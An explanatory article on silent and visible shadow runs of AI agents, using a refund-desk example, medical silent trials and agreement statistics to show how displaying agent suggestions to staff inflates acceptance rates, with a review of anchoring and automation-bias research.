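# Silent and visible shadow runs of AI agents: how showing suggestions to staff changes the comparison

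## What a shadow run is, and who sees the agent's output

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model connected to other software, that carries out a task in several steps. It takes in a request, looks things up in a company's systems, picks an action and, if the company allows it, takes that action. Companies that plan to hand work to an agent often start with a shadow run, in which the agent gets real cases while staff continue to handle those cases as usual. The staff's decisions take effect, the agent's answers go into a log, and someone later compares the two to judge whether the agent can take over part of the work.

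For example, an online shop's refund desk might receive 1,000 requests during a shadow run, each ending in one of five outcomes: a full refund, a partial refund, store credit, a refusal, or escalation to a supervisor. One customer writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid. A clerk reads the message, checks the order and the returns policy, and grants a partial refund. The agent receives the same message and order record and chooses store credit. The customer gets the partial refund and never learns of the agent's answer. The shop logs the request with both outcomes. At the end of the run it has 1,000 such pairs, which it can sort by outcome, clerk or kind of complaint.

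A pair's value as evidence depends on whether the clerk saw the agent's answer before deciding, which the log entry doesn't show. If the clerk chose a partial refund without seeing it, the pair holds two separate judgements of the same cracked lid. If "store credit" was already on the screen beside the customer's message, the clerk's choice is partly a response to that suggestion, even if the clerk disagreed with it.

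### Degrees of visibility

In a silent run, the staff doing the work never see the agent's output. In a visible run, they see it as a suggestion or a draft before their decision is final. These are the two clear cases, but a company can choose from several settings.

| Setting | What the refund clerk sees | Where it can affect the clerk's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never shown | Nothing; the agent's outcome goes straight to the log | Nowhere |
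| Shown after the decision | The agent's outcome, once the clerk has closed the request | Not on this request, but possibly on later ones |
| Shown on request | A button that brings up the agent's outcome | On requests where the clerk presses it |
| Shown before the decision | "Suggested: store credit" beside the customer's message | On every request |
| Pre-filled in the form | The outcome field already set to store credit, with the amount entered | On every request, and any other answer takes extra work |

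Great Ormond Street Hospital in London used the strictest setting for six months in 2024. A model predicted the length of stay for each of 1,052 admissions, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a risk model at Amsterdam UMC that runs in "silent-running mode". It writes its scores into the health record system, where researchers can access them, on the understanding that nobody uses them in care. In *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, a 2026 guide for surgeons, the outputs stay out of the medical record altogether. The refund desk also has to choose where to store the agent's answers. If they appear in the notes at the bottom of the ticket, a curious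 clerk will eventually scroll down and read one, and the run will no longer be silent.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has used several of the settings in turn. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to comment on a clinician's notes, diagnosis and treatment plan. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in about 60% of visits. In a run of this kind, workers choose which cases are assisted. If refund clerks, for example, press the button mainly when a request puzzles them, comparing the requests where they pressed it with the rest largely means comparing hard requests with easy ones.

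The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically each time the clinician finishes typing in an important field and moves on. It returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore, or a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The tool therefore combines compulsory and optional viewing, and its feedback arrives after the clinician has written a first answer but can still change it. Penda first considered calling the model only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and felt awkward about taking them back. A suggestion at that point still formally comes before the decision, because the record is open, but it is much less likely to influence the clinician.

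Pre-filling favours the agent's answer most. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a support desk whose model works in the same interface as the human operators and can click buttons, choose from menus and fill in fields. In copilot mode, the model may carry out routine steps without asking, and the operator approves or corrects the steps that reach the customer, such as sending a message or closing the chat. The model may therefore have done much of the work before the operator is asked to approve a step. The operator can agree with one click but has to do the step by hand to disagree.

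### Seeing the answer and knowing about the agent

The word "silent" covers two separate things, whether staff see the agent's output and whether they know an agent is running. A refund clerk who never sees the agent's output may still have heard about the agent at a team meeting. Another clerk may open a form, find "store credit" selected, and take it for an ordinary software default without realizing that an agent selected it.

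Published silent runs tend to hide the output from staff but not the project itself. In a Toronto hospital study described below, the clinicians did not see the model's predictions, but the researchers asked for their views on the tool in clinical team meetings. At Penda, half of the clinicians in each clinic had the second version of the tool. For the rest, it ran in what Korom and colleagues call shadow mode, logging its responses without displaying them. Those clinicians worked beside colleagues who were receiving the alerts, so they almost certainly knew the tool existed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised experiment, the software generated diagnostic suggestions for every consultation but displayed them only in some. The doctors could tell at once whether suggestions were being displayed, but the adjudicators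 who marked the diagnoses could not tell which consultations had displayed them.

Knowing about the agent and seeing its output affect the comparison differently. A clerk who knows about the agent but hasn't seen its answer of store credit for the cracked kettle can't be swayed by that answer. The clerk may still work differently, since people who know they are being compared may take more care than usual. A report of a silent run should therefore state whether staff knew about the agent, as well as that they didn't see its output.

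### Silent trials in medicine

The silent run is best documented in medicine, where researchers usually call it a silent trial. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) define it in *The silent trial* as testing a model on patients in real time without showing its predictions to the clinicians who would use it, so that they cannot influence care. In their scheme, it is the second of three stages, after development on existing data and before a clinical evaluation in which the model does influence care. They use it to find out whether the patients or the data have changed since training, whether the model serves some groups of patients worse than others, how it fits into a clinic visit, and what patients and staff think of it.

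The best-known example is their own model, which predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys with hydronephrosis will need surgery. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine drains badly. In many infants it resolves by itself, but others have an obstruction that needs an operation. Until doctors know which it is, the child has an ultrasound every three to six months, often for years, and sometimes painful invasive tests. The dataset had 1,643 kidneys, and the model reached an AUC of 0.90 on a randomly drawn fifth of them.

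AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's scores separate two groups. For a model that detects obstructed kidneys, it is the probability that a randomly chosen obstructed kidney gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. The glossary in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* explains that an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUC does not depend on a particular cut-off, but a clinic has to choose one to use the model. At that cut-off, sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag.

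From August to December 2020, the clinical team treated patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the images from the same visits and recorded its output. The model's AUC on these 523 kidneys was 0.50. At the researchers' preset cut-off, it flagged every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average against 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney moved the AUC only to 0.51. The problem was the file format. The training images were processed JPEGs, whereas the new ones were PNGs, some processed and some not. When the team put the new images through the same processing, saved them as JPEGs and read them in again, the AUC rose to 0.85.

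The AUC of 0.85 somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it comes from the same 523 kidneys the researchers had used to diagnose the fault. A second silent trial on 711 other kidneys gives better evidence, and there a model retrained on the old and new data reached an AUC of 0.91. The recovery was less complete than this AUC suggests. Specificity was 54%, compared with 69% in the original test, so the model still raised false alarms on nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys. Sensitivity was 97%.

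The case is instructive because the fault was so ordinary. The original test could not have caught it, because it used a random fifth of the old images, which had the same format as the other four fifths. Running the model on live cases exposed the fault within months. Since no clinician had seen the predictions, the fault harmed nobody and did not affect the surgeons' decisions, which were the yardstick for the model. This is one image classifier at one hospital, and it carries over to office work only by analogy, though the analogy is close. A shop that tests its agent on neatly exported tickets may find that live requests arrive as forwarded email chains with a photograph attached. An engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot*, gives a similar anecdote about an unnamed financial platform, which learned in its shadow period that its software had been corrupting the format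 of 18% of transactions without raising any error.

Medicine has more experience of silent trials than business does, but no common standard for them. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026), Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues went through 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and found 75 that described a silent trial. These articles varied widely in their terms, descriptions and reasons for running a trial. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what turned out to be true in the clinic. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov complained that some trials had relied on measures of no clinical use. Her co-author Melissa McCradden leads Project CANAIRI, an international consortium that is writing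 guidance on silent trials, and would like the trials to become mandatory. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues reviewed related work in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) and also judged this "bridge" phase to be conceptually unsettled.

Researchers also disagree about the definition. Kwong and colleagues require that clinicians not see the predictions. For CANAIRI, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, define a silent trial as putting the system into its intended operational setting without affecting patient care, and list "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms. A hospital that showed clinicians each prediction after the visit would meet the consortium's definition for that patient but, read strictly, not the Toronto one. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* uses the term even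 more loosely, calling its study of 493 past hospital admissions a "shadow-mode" evaluation and recommending a prospective shadow run as the next step. Replaying old cases keeps the staff's answers free of the agent's influence, but it doesn't expose the agent to live data, which is where the problems arose in Toronto.

### The usual rollout in companies

Most advice to companies recommends the same order: a silent run, then a period in which staff approve or edit the agent's drafts, then autonomy over a narrow range of cases. At the refund desk, the shop might log the agent's answers for some weeks without showing them to the clerks, then display them as suggestions, and finally let the agent issue small full refunds by itself while refusals still go to a person.

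An agent must pass promotion gates, which are measured thresholds, to move between stages and get more authority. In the scheme on tianpan.co, an agent leaves the silent stage only if it beats the existing process by a statistically significant margin and does no worse for any segment of users. The length of the stage depends on how many kinds of case have come through, so covering a rare type of transaction may take weeks. Later gates depend on how often staff accept the agent's suggestions, and the threshold for internal tools is commonly 70%. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which sets out a 90-day plan for smaller companies, treats the shadow stage as the most important discipline because it reveals missing data, invented answers, fragile connections between systems and employees' unrecorded correction work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) offers a checklist for companies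 to sort the agent's decisions by whether a person reviews them beforehand, afterwards or not at all.

There are fewer accounts from organisations that have deployed such systems, and they depart from the order recommended above. Borovkov and colleagues describe a support desk at T-Tech. In the first stage, which typically lasts a week or at least one business cycle, the team records only the human operators. It trains the model on those records and checks offline how well the model's predicted actions match the operators' actions. The second stage is copilot mode. In the third, a second model scores each proposed action, and the system carries out only those above a threshold that the team sets from the operators' earlier acceptances and rejections. At first a person still confirms the closing step of every session. Later the system can complete whole sessions by itself, but if quality indicators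 worsen for some type of request, that type returns to copilot mode.

In the rollout's week-long test, with about 15,500 customers in each group, operators' active time per customer fell from 227 to 139 seconds, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator, and blind ratings of how correctly cases were resolved showed no significant change. But the model never worked on live requests with its answers hidden from the operators. The nearest substitute was the offline check. On a first rollout, this check uses records from operators who had no suggestions, so it is more like the replay of old antibiotic cases than the Toronto trial.

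Other organisations have arranged the stages differently. At the software company Zup, according to *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), developers start in an approval mode, where they confirm every file edit and every command, and move to autonomous mode as their own confidence grows. Penda ran its silent and visible versions side by side, with clinicians assigned at random, so it could count the alerts that clinicians who saw none would have received over the same weeks. A silent run followed by a visible one cannot provide that count. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left only slightly fewer visits with an unresolved red alert than clinicians who saw none. Penda concluded that its staff were often disregarding good advice, and began coaching them.

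Some vendors use "silent" for a stage in which staff see all of the agent's output. In *AI Silent Mode* (Lishchynska, 2026), the chatbot company BotsCrew uses "Silent Mode" for a phase in which the agent drafts each email or record update and a person approves, edits or rejects it before it leaves the company. The agent is silent towards customers and suppliers, whereas in a hospital's silent trial it is silent towards staff. *AI Silent Mode* reserves "shadow mode" for a run whose output reaches nobody. Its Silent Mode is a visible run in the terms used here, so an approval rate from it comes from people who had the agent's draft in front of them when they decided.

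## What an agreement rate measures

Silent and visible shadow runs can both produce the same dashboard figure, such as "agreement with staff, 80%". At the refund desk, the shop calculates it by dividing the number of requests on which clerk and agent chose the same outcome by the total number of requests. If the clerks worked without seeing the agent's output, the figure is blind agreement (*a*). If they saw the output first, it is visible agreement (*v*), which companies usually call the acceptance rate.

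Two more rates link *a* to *v*. Among requests on which the clerk, left alone, would have disagreed with the agent, the adoption rate, *s*, is the share on which the clerk takes the agent's answer after seeing it. Among requests on which the clerk would have agreed with the agent anyway, *r* is the share on which the clerk abandons the shared answer after seeing the suggestion. For example, a clerk about to grant store credit for the cracked kettle might see the agent suggest store credit, suspect the software is designed to save the shop money, and grant a refund instead.

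### From blind to visible agreement

Clerks and agent would have matched on a share *a* of requests, and the clerks keep all of those matches except the fraction *r*. They would have differed on the remaining share, 1 − *a*, and the clerks turn a fraction *s* of those differences into matches. Adding the two gives

*v* = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*s*

Suppose that no clerk ever abandons a shared answer, so *r* = 0, that blind agreement is 0.6, and that clerks adopt half of the suggestions they would not have come up with themselves. Visible agreement is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The agent is no better than it was at 60%. (How large the rise is in experiments is a matter for a later section.)

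The acceptance rate *v* alone is not enough to work out the blind agreement *a*. When *r* is zero, an acceptance rate of 0.9 could come from *a* = 0.9 and *s* = 0, where the agent matches the clerks on 90% of requests and the clerks ignore its suggestions. It could also come from *a* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.8, where the agent matches the clerks on half of the requests and the clerks switch to its answer on 80% of the rest. Any blind agreement from 0 to 0.9 is possible, so the acceptance rate gives only an upper limit on *a*. If *r* is above zero, it doesn't give even that, because *a* can be higher than *v*.

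Researchers who study AI advice measure the two quantities separately. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a study of people's confidence in their own decisions, uses an "agreement fraction", which is *v*, and a "switch fraction", the share of initial disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the reason for the second measure: acceptance includes both people who already held the AI's view and people who relied on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, and leave it undefined when the two match. Their decision-maker can only pick between those two recommendations, which amounts to setting *r* to zero. A refund clerk with five outcomes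 to choose from may react to a suggestion by settling on a third answer.

The shop can calculate the agreement fraction from the log of a visible run. The switch fraction and Guo and colleagues' measure also require the clerk's answer from before they saw the advice. A visible run normally doesn't collect that answer, so the shop needs another design to find out what the clerk would have done alone.

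### Correcting for chance

Two clerks who chose outcomes at random would still sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects the measure of agreement for this. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each outcome. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

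If the clerk and the agent each use the five outcomes equally often, the probability that both choose a full refund by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability that they agree by chance on any of the five is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2. Agreement of 60% then gives a kappa of (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5, and agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.75.

Real refund desks rarely use every outcome equally often. Suppose both sides grant a full refund on 80% of requests and use each of the other four outcomes 5% of the time. They would then agree 65% of the time by chance, so 80% agreement has a kappa of only 0.43, and 60% agreement is worse than chance. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) discusses how such imbalance affects estimates of reliability and recommends reporting confidence intervals and the pattern of disagreements with the headline figure. For the refund desk,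 if 600 of 1,000 requests match, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. For an outcome that came up only 50 times, it is about 14 points.

The shop also has to decide what counts as agreement, such as whether the agent's proposed £10 refund on the kettle matches the clerk's £8 refund. This choice can change the agreement rate considerably. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), pairs of annotators, people who assign labels or scores to items, gave identical scores 73.56% of the time, for a kappa of 0.4. When scores one level apart also counted as agreement, the rate was 86.38% and the kappa 0.69.

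Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but not for the influence of visible suggestions on staff. At the evenly balanced desk, kappa rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when staff can see the suggestions, and the raw rate rises from 60% to 80%.

### Agreement is not correctness

The comparison so far has not considered which answers were right. For the refund desk, we can define the right outcome as the one an experienced supervisor would choose with the returns policy at hand and no queue waiting. Suppose a supervisor reviewed all 1,000 requests from a silent run. The clerk and the agent were both right on 550, only the clerk was right on 200, and only the agent was right on 150. Both were wrong on the other 100, and they gave the same wrong answer on 50 of those. Blind agreement is therefore 600 out of 1,000, while the clerks were right on 750 requests and the agent on 700.

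If clerks see the agent's suggestions on the same requests and *r* is zero, the suggestions can make a difference only on the 400 requests where clerk and agent would otherwise have differed. The table compares clerks who adopt half of the differing suggestions, regardless of merit, with clerks who are more selective.

| Per 1,000 requests | No suggestion shown | Clerks adopt half of every kind | Clerks adopt selectively |
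|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted where only the clerk was right (200) | – | 100 | 50 |
| Adopted where only the agent was right (150) | – | 75 | 120 |
| Adopted where both were wrong, with different answers (50) | – | 25 | 30 |
| Agreement | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| Correct final answers | 750 | 725 | 820 |
| Wrong answers on which clerk and agent agree | 50 | 175 | 130 |

At both desks with suggestions, agreement is 800 and the clerks adopt 200 of 400 suggestions. But one desk gives 25 fewer correct answers than the clerks managed unaided, and the other gives 70 more. Agreement of 800 could also occur with 550 correct answers, if the clerks adopted suggestions on exactly the 200 requests they had got right unaided, or with 900, if they adopted all 150 suggestions that improved on their own answer and the 50 that made no difference.

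Copying suggestions indiscriminately lowers the clerks' total here because the agent is right slightly less often than they are. The more suggestions they copy, the closer their total comes to the agent's 700. If the agent had been right more often than the clerks, copying half of its suggestions at random would have raised their total.

Guo and colleagues' framework separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss through relying on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Both desks adopt half of the differing suggestions, a rate at which perfect choices would yield 900 correct answers. So the whole shortfall, 175 answers at one desk and 80 at the other, comes from the choice of cases. (Guo and colleagues' own benchmark is less demanding than perfection. It is the best that a rational person could do with the information available.)

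Real people seem to fall somewhere between the two desks. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. Person and AI differed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. They could tell good advice from bad to some degree, but they mostly stuck to what they already thought. None of these tasks was office work with an agent, so the figures can't be used directly in a refund desk's calculations, but they show that *s* differs between right and wrong suggestions.

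The bottom row of the table matters most to a shop that reviews only the requests where clerk and agent disagreed. That review misses 50 wrong answers in a silent run, but 130 or 175 when clerks see the suggestions, because they have adopted the agent's mistakes and those requests now count as agreement.

Blind agreement can serve as a lower bound on the agent's accuracy, but the same effect undoes this. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that a model's accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with a person if, where the person is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to give the person's wrong one. The silent run meets this condition. The clerks were wrong on 250 requests, and the agent was right on 150 of these and gave the clerk's wrong answer on 50. Blind agreement of 60% is therefore a valid lower bound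 on the agent's true accuracy of 70%. At the desk where clerks adopt half of the agent's suggestions, they are wrong on 275 requests, and on 175 of those they give the same wrong answer as the agent. The condition fails, and agreement of 80% overstates the agent's accuracy by ten points.

### Agreement between two workers

Few companies can afford to have a supervisor judge every request. It is cheaper to measure how often two workers agree on the same case. Researchers have often treated this rate as a ceiling, reasoning that no machine can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance.

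The agreement between two people doesn't limit how well a model can agree with them. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with a simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes with some randomness, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. On 100 new items, averaged over 100 repetitions, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. The model always chose the likelier class, so only one annotator's randomness lowered its agreement with that annotator, while the randomness of both lowered their agreement with each other.

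The same thing can happen at the refund desk. If each clerk chooses the outcome the policy calls for 80% of the time, and their independent mistakes fall evenly on the other four outcomes, two clerks match on 65% of requests. A faultless agent matches each of them on 80%. But this advantage depends on the agent having the information the clerks use. Richie and colleagues also ran versions in which the annotators relied on a variable hidden from the model. If that variable mattered enough, the model agreed with the annotators less than they agreed with each other. An agent that can't open the customer's photograph of the kettle is also missing information the clerks use.

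Agreement between workers is still a better reference point than 100%. If two clerks match on 65% of requests, an agent that matches a clerk on 60% agrees with clerks nearly as often as they agree with each other, and expecting 90% would be unreasonable. The agreement rate between clerks can also be used to estimate an upper limit on their average accuracy. Xu and colleagues showed that, if one person being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the average accuracy of a large group is at most about the square root of its agreement rate. For 65% this gives a limit of 81%, close to the true 80% in the example.

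Shopify, the e-commerce company, describes on its engineering blog how it tuned a language model that grades conversations, raising its kappa with human graders from 0.02 to 0.61. The kappa among the humans was 0.69. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) point out in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that there is no standard for how close is close enough. Their test leaves out each of at least three annotators in turn and checks whether the model or the omitted annotator better matches the rest. The model gets a small allowance for being cheaper, and passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

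That test requires the same people to label everything, which is hard to arrange at a refund desk that works in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. It takes at least three human answers per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement within the group grows by more than a set margin, by default a tenth. Models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. In many of the passes, replacing a human answer with the model's raised agreement.

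These tests were developed for labelling texts, images, audio and video, so applying them to an agent that acts in company systems is an extrapolation. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough, so a shop could give each of 100 requests to three clerks. The clerks must answer without seeing the agent's suggestions, because clerks who have all seen "Suggested: store credit" will agree more with one another as well as with the agent.

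### Promotion by acceptance rate

Much practical advice ignores all this and uses visible agreement to decide when an agent should get more autonomy. tianpan.co's *The Autonomy Dial* (2026) recommends letting an agent act first and ask for confirmation once people accept more than 90% of its suggestions unchanged, on the grounds that above that rate "the human is adding friction without adding value". Below 70%, it recommends keeping the agent at its current level of autonomy. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) calls for four weeks with more than 95% of recommendations accepted before an agent may act and notify people afterwards, for example by issuing customer refunds within limits. The framework's table of promotion criteria lists this acceptance rate as "accuracy".

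The rule is attractive because every visible run already produces the number. For it to work, acceptance would have to reflect what reviewers would have decided alone. With an adoption rate of 0.8, clerks who would have chosen the agent's answer on only half of the requests still accept 90% of its suggestions. Tiredness also raises the rate, since a clerk who has stopped reading accepts everything. The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue among the main risks of the same stage in which it counts acceptances. *The Autonomy Dial* calls a 95% confirmation rate "rubber-stamping" and takes it as a sign that the step may be unnecessary, but if nobody is checking, the agent may be making any number of mistakes. For a later stage, the same article warns that interventions can fall to near zero because people have stopped paying attention, and recommends planting test cases to detect this.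 Test cases would be at least as useful at the first gate.

For the agreement rate to measure accuracy, accepted answers would also have to be right. At the desk where clerks adopt half of all suggestions, more than a fifth of the 800 agreed answers are wrong.

An agreement rate also leaves out the cost of the mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose clerks accept 900 of 1,000 suggestions and reject 100, of which 80 were real mistakes that would have cost the shop £40 each. Their review saved £3,200. At a minute per request and £30 an hour, it cost £500. The agent meets the 90% mark, yet reviewing its suggestions saves about six times what the review costs. *The Autonomy Dial* tells teams to weigh the severity of the remaining 5% at its second gate, and the same reasoning applies to the remaining 10% at the first.

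An overall rate can also hide low acceptance in the cases that matter. If staff accept 95% of suggestions on 900 routine returns and 45% on 100 claims for damaged goods, the overall rate is 90%. tianpan.co's *Shadow to Autopilot* warns of the same problem with accuracy in the silent stage, where a drop of 20% in a segment with a tenth of the traffic can disappear in the average. A gate based on acceptance also needs a breakdown by segment.

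The lower threshold is better justified. If clerks who would have chosen the agent's answer on their own rarely reject it after seeing it, an acceptance rate of 70% means that blind agreement is about 70% or less. Low acceptance is therefore evidence that staff and the agent often reach different answers, but it doesn't show that the agent is at fault.

Suppose an agent is right on 950 of 1,000 requests and the clerks working with it are right on 700. Both are right on 670, only the agent on 280, only the clerks on 30, and on the other 20 both are wrong in different ways. If the clerks ignore the suggestions, their answers match 67% of them, and the agent fails the 70% threshold as unreliable. If the same clerks adopted 80% of the suggestions that differed from their own answers, acceptance would be about 93% and the agent would pass. The agent's accuracy is the same in both cases, so whether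 it passes depends on how willing the clerks are to defer. Clerks who overrule this agent usually make the outcome worse, and they do the most damage when acceptance is low, which is when the threshold keeps them in charge.

Agreement with staff is a poor measure of this agent's quality, even when staff decide without seeing its suggestions. Calderon and colleagues note that the usual measures in annotation can show whether a model matches people but not whether it is better than they are. *Migrating a Workflow to Claude Cowork*, a rollout guide from the vendor CallSphere, treats every disagreement in the shadow stage as a shortcoming of the agent to fix before the next run. With the agent just described, 280 of the 330 disagreements are the clerks' mistakes, so a team that followed the guide would teach the agent to repeat them.

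## Why people move towards a suggestion: anchoring, automation bias and advice-taking

The adoption rates used so far, with clerks taking half or 80% of the differing suggestions, were examples. Psychological research on anchoring, automation bias and advice-taking bears on what the rate is likely to be in practice. These three bodies of research developed largely separately and have different terms for what looks like the same event in a refund desk's log, where a clerk sees the agent's answer and ends up closer to it than they would have alone.

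In anchoring, people's judgements shift towards a value they have already seen, whether or not it is informative. Automation bias is following an automated aid instead of checking. Advice-taking is revising an answer in response to someone else's, and doing so may be wise or foolish.

| | What moves the person | How researchers test for it | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A value already in mind when the person starts to judge | Give two groups different arbitrary numbers and compare their estimates | The form shows £10 and the clerk awards £9; had it shown £5, the clerk would have awarded £6 |
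| Automation bias | Reliance on the aid as a substitute for looking | Make the aid fail on known cases and compare with people who have no aid | The clerk accepts "store credit" without opening the photograph |
| Advice-taking | Another opinion, which the person weighs against their own | Collect an answer, show the advice, collect the answer again | The clerk settles on £6, reads the agent's £16 and changes to £9 |

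### Anchoring

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether a quantity, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the quantity. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65. This 20-point difference was over a third of the 55-point gap between the meaningless starting numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

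People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave other students the same product in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few figures and extrapolated, so the order that started with bigger figures led to higher estimates. A silent run therefore removes only the anchor that comes from the agent. A clerk may still anchor on the £25 a customer asked for, or on the £12 the clerk just refunded someone else.

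Psychologists disagree about why anchoring happens. Tversky and Kahneman attribute it to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from the number, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. The main rival explanation is selective recall. On this account, asking whether the percentage is above or below 65 makes people think of reasons why it might be about 65, and those reasons then come to mind when they estimate. Paying people for accuracy didn't help, which is some evidence against the idea that they stop early to save effort. It isn't decisive, because people who want to be accurate may still not know that they need to adjust further.

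A third proposal is that large corrections feel extreme. Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, ran seven studies with 5,279 participants. In six of them, people were less likely to adjust beyond a given amount when that amount was closer to the largest adjustment allowed, even though the limit was clearly irrelevant to the right answer. If this carries over to office software, the limit a form places on corrections could influence the size of a refund. A clerk who may change the agent's figure by up to £5 might see a £4 correction as drastic, but as modest if the limit were £20.

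The accounts differ on whether reading the customer's message carefully would help a clerk. If people stop adjusting too soon, more effort should help. If the cause is selective recall, a clerk who has seen "store credit" may read every word of the message and still notice mainly the facts that favour store credit. None of these experiments used refund outcomes, and almost all of the classic ones asked for numbers, so anchoring in the strict sense applies most directly to the amount of a refund and only by extension to the choice among five outcomes.

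### Automation bias

Researchers divide automation bias into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows an aid's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people with and without an aid on a simulated flying task, described in detail in a report to NASA by Skitka, in *Automation*. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. These events occurred 100 times over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half of the students also had a message panel that announced events and showed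 which action to take. The experimenters told them that the panel could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The panel was correct on 88 events, gave no message for six, and was wrong on another six.

The students with the panel missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while those without one missed 3% of the same events. The students with the panel also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have spotted each error by glancing at the gauges or map. Of the 39 students in the analysis, one followed none of the six wrong instructions and nine followed all of them.

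Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the experiment to the industry as a warning about cockpit design, and the errors justify that warning. But the students with the panel did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the students without it, because the panel helped them on the 88 events where it was right. Their score nearly matched the panel's own reliability, as one would expect of people who mostly follow an aid.

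The students estimated on average that the panel caught 81% of events, when it caught 94%, so they did not follow it because they thought it was excellent. A company also cannot rely on what experienced staff say about their own checking. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that such a message was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire. Similarly, if refund clerks say in a survey that they always check the agent's suggestions, the company learns what they believe is good practice, not whether they follow it.

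Skitka also tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working with a second person made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Telling students that they must verify each instruction did not reliably help. Only explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reliably helped, cutting the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but it had no effect on omissions.

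When a clerk accepts a wrong suggestion, a reviewer can find the error by rechecking the accepted requests. Omissions are harder to find from the log. Suppose the agent suggests an ordinary partial refund for the kettle and doesn't flag that the customer has already had a refund for it. If the clerk misses this too, the log records agreement on a partial refund, and the entry contains no sign of the earlier one.

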